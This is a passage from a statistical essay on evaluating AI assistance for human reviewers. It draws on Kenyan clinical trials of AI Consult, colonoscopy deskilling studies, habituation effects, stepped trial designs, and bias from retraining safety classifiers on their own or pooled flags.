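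The comparison becomes less reliable once clinicians learn from the alerts. At the start of the study, at least one section was red on its first check in about 45% of visits with AI Consult. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while the comparison group stayed at 45% to 50%. In the invented example, suppose clinicians with the tool learn to avoid the mistakes behind 100 of the 450 flags, and 60 of those 100 visits contain errors when alerts are hidden. The other 350 visits contain 140 errors with alerts hidden and 110 with alerts shown. Across all flagged visits, the error rate is 44% with alerts hidden and 31% with alerts shown, a difference of 13 points. Among the 350 visits that would be flagged under both policies, the rates are 40% and 31%, a difference of 9 points.

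The same caution applies to Korom and colleagues' finding that, in visits with at least one red diagnosis alert, shown or hidden, diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower with AI Consult, about twice the 16.0% reduction across all visits. Clinicians' learning and earlier alerts in the same visit may have changed which visits got a red alert, although it makes sense that the tool would help most in those visits. The 16.0% reduction doesn't have this problem because it includes visits with and without red alerts.

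A chat company that ran a new classifier silently alongside the old one would have to decide whether anyone should monitor the hidden alerts. In Penda's comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the silent tool had logged several red alerts about the need to examine the heart and lungs more closely. Penda's reviewers concluded that the lapse in care might have been prevented if the clinician had seen and followed these alerts.

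### What the alert counts alone would have suggested

Penda's main measure of the tool's use was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final signal for at least one section was red. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups, then fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The physicians' ratings showed a smaller reduction in errors, 16% for diagnosis and 13% for treatment, so a manager who saw only the "left in red" rates might wrongly conclude that the tool had halved serious errors.

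When Korom and colleagues had language models do the rating instead, the results for treatment fell between the two. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors, and those of o3, another OpenAI model, showed 19.1% fewer. The researchers acknowledge that these estimates may be inflated because clinicians had revised their notes in response to a similar model. An AI company that uses one language model to advise its reviewers and a related one to grade them would have the same problem.

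Clinicians can clear an alert without changing a patient's care. Suppose a clinician listens to a child's chest, hears nothing wrong and doesn't record the examination. The model returns red because the examination seems to be missing. The clinician adds "chest clear", and the signal turns green. The fuller record may help whoever sees the child next, but the child gets the same treatment. A less careful clinician could add the same words without having listened.

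Penda also gave clinicians a reason to clear alerts. From March, it told each clinician with AI Consult their left-in-red rate and their rank among colleagues, and it offered coaching and recognition. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) credits this with lowering the rate. Rated errors also fell further after the coaching began. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, with an interval from a 3.0% increase to an 11.1% reduction, and 12.7% afterwards. So the coaching probably reduced errors as well as the left-in-red rate, but the fall in the rate greatly overstated the improvement.

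Alert counts can also rise without any decline in care. A longer note gives the model more to flag, and each edit triggers another check, so a clinician who revises a plan three times may get more alerts than one who ignores the first alert. Penda also adjusted the tool's instructions during the first month, so a fall in alerts over that period could have come from looser thresholds. The hidden alerts help to rule this out, because a change in thresholds would have affected both groups.

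### Asking patients what happened

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), measured outcomes that don't depend on the notes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system with the tool disabled. Each clinician's patients formed a cluster. The trial enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025 and analysed 9,347 of them. The researchers don't report any silent alerts in the comparison group, so they could compare all patients between the two groups but not flagged patients alone.

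The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This meant returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 without knowing the patient's group, and tried again daily if nobody answered. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event without seeing the clinician's group or the tool's output. A patient's outcome could therefore enter the data whether or not the model had flagged the visit.

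Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, and neither clearly differs from no effect. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

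Such a reversal can happen when clinics differ in their failure rates and the groups are spread unevenly across them. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at two clinics, from 4% to 3% at one and from 1% to 0.75% at the other. If 600 of 1,000 patients with the tool attend the first clinic, but only 300 of 1,000 without it do, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.9% without. The trial's groups were also spread unevenly, with 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group at the Kawangware clinic, but 90 and 585 at Pipeline. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, though it relies on a statistical model fitted to fewer than 200 failures.

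The trial lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group, about 1% of all patients. Follow-up was far better than in the 2025 study, where Penda's routine calls reached fewer than 40%. But failures were so rare that even these few lost patients could matter in an extreme case. If all 61 in the AI group had failed and none of the 29 in the comparison group had, the raw failure rates would be 3.4% in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. In the reverse case, they would be 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is likely, and the rates would hardly change if a tenth of the lost patients in each group had failed.

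The researchers found no sign that the tool harmed patients. There were 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group, and the review panel attributed none of them to the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A review of alerts can't measure how often the model missed a dangerous mistake. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance was safe, but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and shouldn't count as evidence that the two policies are equally safe.

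The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. Researchers from Kenya, Britain and PATH ran it with Penda staff. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting.

### Why fewer rated errors need not mean fewer treatment failures

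The two studies' results are consistent, since AI Consult improved the ratings of visit notes in both and neither study detected a benefit to patients. In the 2026 trial, the panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). Among the patients Penda reached in the 2025 study, 3.8% of the group with the tool and 4.3% of the group without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

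One reason is that most rated errors do not lead to a treatment failure. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the comparison group's visits in 2025, while treatment failed for about 2% of patients in 2026. If failures fell by 13%, in line with rated treatment errors, they would drop from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.5. The trial's interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more, so it includes a drop of that size.

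The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. With their other assumptions unchanged, detecting a 13% reduction would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Another possibility is that the notes improved more than the care. The best evidence for this comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in which health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. In the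 2026 Kenyan trial, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, which could raise a rating more than it improved the care.

Patients' reports have a different weakness, because patients may judge care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere after a prescription that physicians rated inappropriate, compared with 12.3% after an appropriate one. If a tool stops clinicians from prescribing needless antibiotics, more patients could therefore return with complaints, and some of those visits might count as treatment failures. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of diagnosing high blood pressure.

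The 2026 trial may also have tested a smaller difference between policies. It offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, and the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had fully followed only 19.5% of them. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult. If they kept the habits they had learned from it, their patients would have benefited too, and the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of introducing the tool to clinicians new to it.

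## Human reviewers who change with exposure to AI

Clinicians who have used an AI tool may work differently even when it is off, which could have made the comparison in the second Kenyan trial less clear. Researchers have looked for this effect in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

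An adenoma enters the record only if the doctor finds it. The focus population is everyone who has an adenoma, and the reached cases are the people in whom the doctor finds one. Nobody knows how many other people have one, so hospitals track the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

### Detection without AI in four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI then switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors worked with it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after its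 arrival.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If using AI caused this fall, a trial run entirely in the later period would be misleading. It would show a gain of about 3 points from AI, even though doctors using AI found adenomas about 3 points less often than they had before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, which could have happened only where the doctors in the comparison group had used AI themselves. Chance could explain either of the 3-point differences.

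The study can't show that AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that busier, more tired doctors may have found fewer adenomas. Osmani also questions whether doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months.

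The patients in the later period were also slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, which could mean their rates were unusually high by chance in the three months before the AI was introduced.

The result also depends heavily on a few doctors. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop in detections. The rate of the 14 male doctors fell by 2.9 points, and the interval for that change includes zero. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, though these were too rare to rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

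Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, distinguish two ways in which AI could change doctors. *Automation bias* is accepting the AI's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Skill reallocation* is a slower change in which doctors practise less of what the tool does for them and pay more attention to other tasks. Only skill reallocation could directly explain worse results on days without AI, because on those days there is no suggestion to accept. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

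### Later studies disagree

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
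|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss. The less experienced doctors also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

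Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in detection without AI among Japanese doctors who alternated in a similar way. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers acknowledge that because the same doctors worked both ways, they can't easily separate the AI's direct effect from skills doctors may have gained by using it.

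The evidence for lasting deskilling is therefore weak, but these studies can't rule it out because none of them randomly assigned doctors to different histories of AI use.

### Strata that shift with experience

Suppose two doctors were equally good before one of them started using AI. They each examine the same kind of patients on the same day, and 100 of each doctor's patients have an adenoma. Here is how many of the 100 each doctor would find, in invented numbers:

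| Doctor's earlier patients | AI off today | AI on today |
|---|---|---|
| All examined without AI | 70 | 80 |
| All examined with AI | 60 | 76 |

If switching the AI on never makes a doctor miss an adenoma they would otherwise have found, each doctor's patients fall into three strata. The doctor who is new to AI would find an adenoma in 70 patients with or without it (the always-found stratum), in 10 only with it, and in 20 never. For the doctor who is used to AI, the same strata contain 60, 16 and 24 patients.

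Some patients therefore change stratum because of how the doctor examined other people. This violates the assumption in principal stratification that treatment can't change which group a case belongs to. If doctors gain experience with AI during the study, an analyst who assumes that the always-found group is fixed will average over one set of patients in the first month and another in the last.

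Analysts can restore fixed strata by defining them using the doctor's whole history of AI use, but this creates far too many strata. By a doctor's third patient, there are eight possible sequences of AI on and off, including the setting for that patient. The patient's adenoma could be found or missed under each sequence, which gives 2⁸, or 256, possible strata instead of four.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, consider only two comparisons, one for a reviewer seeing the algorithm's advice for the first time and one for a reviewer who has always had it. In each, they sort decisions by whether the reviewer would agree with the algorithm with and without seeing its advice. A decision is "yielding" if the reviewer would disagree when the advice is hidden but agree when it is shown. The same decision can be yielding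 in one comparison but not the other.

Running the software silently, as Penda Health did, shows which growths the software would mark. It doesn't show which growths a doctor with a different history of AI exposure would notice, so it doesn't reveal these strata.

### Four effects of AI assistance

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that take a reviewer's history into account. Write Y(history, today) for the average result, where the history is either "never" or "always" having had AI on earlier cases, and AI is either on or off today. Then:

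global effect = Y(always, on) − Y(never, off)

immediate effect = Y(never, on) − Y(never, off)

habituation effect = Y(always, on) − Y(never, on)

skilling effect = Y(always, off) − Y(never, off)

In the example, the global effect is 76 − 70, or 6 more patients found per 100. The immediate effect is +10 and the habituation effect is −4, which always add up to the global effect. The skilling effect is −10, so when AI is off, doctors accustomed to it find 10 fewer patients per 100 than they would have if they had never used it.

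The global effect is what a hospital would gain by giving every doctor AI permanently. A manager who instead switched the AI off for a day, among doctors used to it, would see detection drop from 76 to 60 patients per 100 and might conclude that the AI helps doctors find 16 more. But the doctors could have found ten of those 16 patients without help if they had never used AI.

The signs of the effects can also suggest what to fix. If the immediate effect is negative but habituation is positive, reviewers need time to learn the tool, and the organisation could train them before they use it on real cases. If the immediate effect is positive but habituation is negative, reviewers may be trusting the tool too much or starting to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing reviewers to find out which, because the two problems require different remedies.

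The effects also help separate exposure from other changes over time, such as the extra workload in Poland. Suppose AI added 12 patients per 100 on the first day of a study and adds only 6 now, while the immediate effect, which is the effect on reviewers who have never used AI, has fallen from 12 to 10. Those 2 points of the drop must come from something other than exposure, such as different patients or busier clinics. The other 4 points come from habituation.

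### Why randomising case by case gives the wrong answer

Most researchers don't examine how reviewers change. Wang and Baiocchi used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to find 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 (18.6%) assessed whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the assistance ended, although in every trial some people used the algorithm more than once. One person checked and corrected Elicit's work, so the count may be slightly off.

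In 52 of the trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so the same reviewer handled some cases with the algorithm and some without. This makes the cases comparable, but seeing the algorithm in some cases could change how a reviewer decides the others. The Dane County bail trial had this design with a single judge, and its analysis assumed that seeing the PSA in one case didn't affect the judge's decision in the next.

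Suppose researchers switch the AI on for a random half of the patients in the colonoscopy example, and half as much exposure changes doctors half as much. Doctors then find 78 patients per 100 with AI and 65 without. The estimated effect is 13, more than twice the global effect of 6. Examining more patients would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 6.

The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi model three ways in which reviewers might change, all without any skilling effect, so that reviewers work as well as ever when the AI is off. In the first model, reviewers develop automation bias. When the AI is on,

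chance of agreeing with the algorithm = q + b + c × E

where q is the chance of agreeing without seeing its advice, b is the immediate increase, and E is a running average of past exposure, from 0 to 1. The number c sets how strongly exposure matters.

Suppose the algorithm is right 80% of the time and c is 0.2. In a long trial, E approaches 1 for reviewers who always have AI but only 0.5 for those who have it half the time, so the second group agrees with the algorithm 10 percentage points less often. Agreeing more often helps in the 80% of cases where the algorithm is right and hurts in the other 20%, so accuracy changes by 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, times as much. The case-by-case trial therefore underestimates the global effect by 6 points. The other models work similarly:

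| Model | How reviewers change | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | They agree with the algorithm more, whether it is right or wrong | −6 points |
| Alert fatigue | They agree less after seeing it make mistakes | +1.2 points |
| Calibrated reliance | They agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong | −10 points |

(For alert fatigue, c is −0.2 and E counts only exposure to mistakes, so the changes are smaller.)

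In the first model, automation bias makes the algorithm more useful than the case-by-case trial suggests, because the model can't represent a reviewer who is more accurate than the algorithm. An expert who usually catches the algorithm's mistakes would do worse by deferring to it more, and the trial would then overestimate the benefit.

Real reviewers may be prone to both automation bias and alert fatigue. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that half of 124 doctors surveyed in a study of US veterans' hospitals thought their AI raised too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found that the detection rate with AI fell from 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day to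 39.9% in later ones. Without AI it stayed at about 40%, so general tiredness doesn't seem to explain the fall. If doctors recover overnight, though, this differs from a change that builds up over months.

### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design, in which researchers randomly assign reviewers to schedules. Some always have AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. An ordinary stepped wedge trial staggers only the starts. Here is a three-month version, with the results from the colonoscopy example in the last column:

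| Schedule | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Found in month 3, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | On | On | On | 76 |
| Never | Off | Off | Off | 70 |
| Start in month 2 | Off | On | On | Not used |
| Start in month 3 | Off | Off | On | 80 |
| Stop in month 2 | On | Off | Off | Not used |
| Stop in month 3 | On | On | Off | 60 |

Each effect in month 3 is now a difference between two randomised groups. The global effect, "always" compared with "never", is +6. The immediate effect, reviewers who have just started compared with "never", is +10. Habituation, "always" compared with reviewers who have just started, is −4. The skilling effect, reviewers who have just stopped compared with "never", is −10. All the groups work in the same month, so a change like the suspension of Polish screening would affect them all.

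In the published design, each period is a single decision. If each period is a month instead, the "immediate" effect becomes an average over the reviewer's first month, during which the reviewer may already have started to habituate.

The design uses reviewers less efficiently than a trial with only "always" and "never" groups. Reviewers who switched before a given month don't contribute to that month's estimates, so fewer reviewers contribute as the trial goes on. The design also needs two schedules for every period. The typical trial in the review had 28 decisions per reviewer, so a switch at every decision would require 56 schedules and at least 56 reviewers. Wang and Baiocchi calculate how many reviewers to put on each schedule to minimize the worst-case error.

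They also ran simulations to see when the design estimates the global effect better than randomising case by case, counting both bias and random error. These are the approximate numbers of reviewers above which the stepped design had the smaller total error:

| Strength of the change (size of c) | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Calibrated reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 | Never in the simulations | 1,247 |
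| 0.1 | 833 | Never in the simulations | 260 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 5,827 | Better at every number tried |

The median trial in the review had 89 reviewers. At that size, case-by-case randomisation would usually come closer to the global effect, despite its bias. The simulations leave out deskilling, which would raise the case-by-case estimate. This would increase the error under alert fatigue, but under the other two models it could reduce the error or even reverse its direction. A case-by-case trial also can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without a model of how reviewers change.

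### What the design leaves unsolved

The design assumes that the algorithm stays fixed throughout the trial, which rules out systems that developers retrain or that adapt to each user.

It also assumes that reviewers don't influence one another. Doctors at the same hospital may talk about the AI's mistakes, or a doctor without AI may pick up a colleague's new habits. Researchers can reduce this influence by assigning whole sites to a schedule. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes how the study of US veterans' hospitals compared 269 doctors at 42 randomly selected sites that had AI with 547 doctors at 97 control sites. Most of the control doctors' colleagues would therefore also have worked without AI. A stepped version would have to divide the sites among many schedules, leaving few on each.

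The design also does not supply outcomes for unreached cases. If 40% of patients have an adenoma, the detection rate in the example is 28% for doctors who never have AI and 30.4% for those who always do. As in OPAL, the trial can measure this rise of 2.4 percentage points, but converting it into 6 more detections per 100 patients with an adenoma requires knowing that 40% of patients have one. Researchers could estimate that share with a random audit, in which a second doctor re-examines some of the patients.

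A company studying its human reviewers would likewise need random audits, repeated for each schedule and period. In the example, doctors working without AI miss 30 patients per 100 if they have never used it and 40 if they are used to it. An audit from the first month would therefore understate how many cases the same people miss later.

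## Reviewers retrained on their own flags

Software reviewers also change with experience if a company keeps retraining them on past verdicts. When a test compares two of them, each may learn from the other's cases, so the test doesn't measure how either would perform alone. The evidence for this comes from recommender platforms, which constantly run A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions) on algorithms that learn from what users click.

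Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They analysed a "25% country-diverted" test on a recommender system with millions of users. Some countries got an algorithm that promoted recently published content, the others kept the old algorithm, and data from all of them went into one training pool. In countries with the old algorithm, users whose tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries also engaged more with recent content. Their explanation is that users in the treated countries taught the shared system which new items were appealing, and the old algorithm then recommended those items too.

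Users might also have influenced friends in the other group, but Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, point out that randomising by country minimises this. Nobody randomised the overlap in tastes, which is a bigger weakness, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis is not fully rigorous. Among the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference, so the influence seems to have run mainly from the new algorithm to the old one. In the worst of their simulations, users took up an algorithm's recommendations at nearly ten times the rate they would have if it had run alone.

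A test should count what an algorithm learns from its own users as part of the algorithm's effect. The bias arises only when the algorithm learns from the competing algorithm's users. The total effect of a safety classifier that the company retrains every week therefore includes whatever the classifier would learn from its own flags.

No published experiment appears to have measured symbiosis bias between safety reviewers, so applying these findings to them is an inference. Online advertising is a close parallel. In the auctions that *BAFF* (2026) describes, only the winning bid produces a log entry, so two models that bid differently produce different data for each other. A safety classifier likewise gets a verdict only on the requests it flags. If two classifiers are both retrained on their combined verdicts, the old one can learn about a new kind of attack that only the new one would have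 flagged.

### When the worse algorithm wins the test

A company may not mind if a test gets the size of an effect wrong, as long as the test still identifies the best option. Li and colleagues studied when tests meet this condition, using *bandit* algorithms, which repeatedly choose one of several options and receive only the result of that option.

A *greedy* algorithm always chooses the option with the best record so far. When it runs alone, it can get stuck on a poor option after a few unlucky results, and its expected losses then grow in proportion to the number of users. If it shares data with an algorithm that sometimes tries other options, it learns from those trials without incurring their losses, and its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs. The other algorithm still incurs those losses, so the greedy one does better in the test even though it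 would do far worse alone.

The test identifies the better algorithm if the other one is worse because it explores too much, since that algorithm keeps choosing inferior options whatever data it receives. Li and colleagues proved both results for particular families of algorithms and confirmed them in simulations with two options that succeed 80% and 20% of the time.

A safety team could make the greedy mistake when it decides whether to keep random audits. Suppose two policies each review 1,000 requests a week. One reviews the 900 requests its model scores highest and audits 100 at random, while the other reviews the 1,000 its model scores highest. The top-scoring requests are harmful 20% of the time if the model is up to date on the latest attacks and 10% of the time if it isn't. Random requests are harmful 1% of the time. Training on the audits is enough to keep any model up to date.

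| Harms found per 1,000 reviews | Sharing training data | Each policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with audits | 181 | 181 |
| Policy without audits | 200 | 100 |

In the test, dropping the audits looks better by 19 harms a week, but once the company drops them everywhere, its reviewers find 81 fewer harms than they would have with audits.

Li and colleagues propose a warning sign for companies that raise a new algorithm's share of traffic in steps. If the overall average gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, the winner may have been benefiting from the loser's data. In this example, the average is 190.5 at an even split and falls to 100 when the policy without audits handles all the traffic. But the warning could come late. If audits on a tenth of the traffic are still enough to keep both models up to date, the average at a 90% share is about 198, which looks like an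 improvement over the even split.

### Keeping the arms apart

In a *data-diverted* test, each algorithm trains only on data from its own arm. In a *cluster-randomised* test, groups of similar users go into the same arm, so each algorithm learns mostly from its own users even if the training pool is shared.

Brennan and colleagues compare these designs using a model in which an algorithm's result is a base level plus a benefit from training data. In a simplified version, write g(a, b) for the benefit to algorithm a if all its training data came from users of algorithm b. Then

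true effect = base(new) + g(new, new) − base(old) − g(old, old)

In an evenly split test with pooled data, each algorithm gets half its benefit from its own arm and half from the other. The bias is therefore

½ × [g(new, old) − g(new, new) + g(old, old) − g(old, new)]

Suppose two safety classifiers would each stop 30% of harm without further training. The new one flags more informative cases, so training on them adds 20 percentage points for the new classifier and 18 for the old one. Training on the cases the old classifier flags adds 10 points for either.

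| | Old classifier stops | New classifier stops | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each policy alone | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Pooled data | 44% | 45% | 1 point |
| Data-diverted | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| Clusters, with 20% of learning from other clusters | 40.8% | 49% | 8.2 points |

Pooling hides nearly all of the new classifier's advantage because the old classifier also trains on the new one's flags. Data diversion prevents this but halves each classifier's training data, which hurts the new one's performance more because it learns more from its own flags. The problem gets worse when the arms are unequal. If the new classifier handles 10% of traffic, it trains on a ninth as much data as the old one. The company can avoid this imbalance by comparing two equal arms and leaving the rest of the traffic out of the analysis.

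Clustering avoids the loss of data but widens the intervals, and it works only if flags from one cluster would teach a reviewer little about the others. Countries with different languages may come close to meeting this condition, but customers' workspaces may not, because people who attack a chat assistant can use the same published techniques anywhere.

*Weighted training* is meant to keep all the data while removing the bias. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) trains an extra model to estimate the chance G that an example with given features came from the new arm. If a share p of users is in that arm, an example gets weight G ÷ p when the new algorithm trains on it and (1 − G) ÷ (1 − p) when the old one does. If the arms are equal in size and 80% of flagged requests of a certain type came from the new classifier, each of those requests counts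 as 1.6 examples for the new classifier and 0.4 for the old one. If only the new classifier flags a type, G is 1 and the old classifier learns nothing from it, just as if the old classifier had run alone.

Si tested the method in a simulated video platform that ranks videos by how likely users are to finish them and how long they are likely to watch. The tests compared two settings for the weight on finishing. Si also ran A/A tests, in which both arms use the same setting, so about 5% should find a significant difference. These are the results for watching time, from 100 simulated tests of each kind with 1.28 million users each:

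| Training method | Bias | Actual standard error | Average reported standard error | A/A tests finding a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −0.059 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 7% |
| Frozen at the start | −0.047 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 6% |
| Separate (data-diverted) | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 65% |
| Weighted | −0.005 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 9% |

Pooling passes the A/A test but has the largest bias, about seven times its reported standard error. The A/A test can't reveal this bias because it compares identical algorithms, and the bias arises when an algorithm is trained on data from a different one. Separate training has little bias, but its results vary about five times as much as the reported standard error suggests. Across the three outcomes Si measured, tests with separate training found differences between identical policies 60% to 94% of the time.

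Weighted training did best overall, although it found a false difference in 45% of A/A tests for one outcome, the share of short videos. It also requires the company to train three models instead of one. As a compromise for ad auctions, *BAFF* suggests sharing the training data but dropping some of the entries on which the two models would have acted very differently. Those entries may be the most useful ones for training safety classifiers.

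### How retraining preserves a blind spot

Retraining can also cause problems when a company has only one reviewer. Suppose users send 10,000 requests about chemistry and 10,000 about software each week, and 5% of each are harmful. The reviewer estimates that 6% of the chemistry requests and 4% of the software requests are harmful. It has time to examine only one kind, so it examines the chemistry requests.

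The verdicts show that 5% of chemistry requests are harmful, and retraining corrects the reviewer's estimate from 6% to 5%. That is still above 4%, so the reviewer keeps examining chemistry requests. It never examines software requests, so nothing corrects its estimate for them. Each week 500 harmful software requests go unrecorded, which is half of all the harm. If the share of software requests that are harmful rose to 20%, the record would look the same.

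Retraining therefore corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If the reviewer had instead overestimated the harm rate for software requests, it would have examined them, and retraining on the results would have corrected the error. The underestimate gets worse if the company counts unexamined requests as harmless when it retrains, because the reviewer's estimate for software then falls from 4% towards zero.

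*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) shows that it can even be rational to stop collecting outcomes. A lender, for example, may learn whether a type of borrower repays only by making loans. If it values present profits more than future ones, its best policy is to lend until its estimate of the repayment rate falls too low, then stop for good. The estimate then never changes, even if it is wrong. But if the lender cares about its average profit over an unlimited future, its best policy always keeps some chance of lending, whatever it currently believes. A safety team that management judges by this month's confirmed harms has the same incentives as a lender that favors present profits.

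Wei also cites work by Kilbertus and co-authors showing that when a rule uses a fixed threshold, every later rule trained on its data can fall short of the best one. Randomizing the existing rule's decisions can prevent this.

*Regime-Conditional Verification (2026)* describes a similar gap in a system that monitors a safety classifier for changes in traffic. An alarm triggers an audit, which supplies labels for repairs. Without an alarm there are no new labels, so nobody can confirm that a change was harmless. Two of the five chains of repairs in the experiments ended this way. Retraining on labels the system already had raised the share of harm the classifier caught by 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five runs the classifier then blocked more harmless requests than its earlier standard allowed.

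A minimum rate of random review would expose the blind spot in software requests, but how quickly depends on how much the harmful share has risen. At a rate of 1%, reviewers see 100 software requests a week. If the harmful share rose to 20%, about 20 of those 100 would be harmful, and the rise would be obvious in the first week. Distinguishing a harmful share of 5% from one of 4% would take much longer, because even after 10 weeks the estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

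### What retraining does to two-stage TMLE

Two-stage TMLE needs every kind of case to have some chance of review, and it needs clusters to be independent. Retraining threatens both, and also changes what the estimate means. The main repairs are:

| Effect of retraining | Repair |
|---|---|
| Review probabilities drift towards zero | Set a minimum random review rate |
| Earlier verdicts influence which cases get reviewed | Log each case's review probability |
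| The policy has no single version | Log model versions, or freeze the model |
| Data from one arm change the other arm's model | Separate the training data, or freeze both models |

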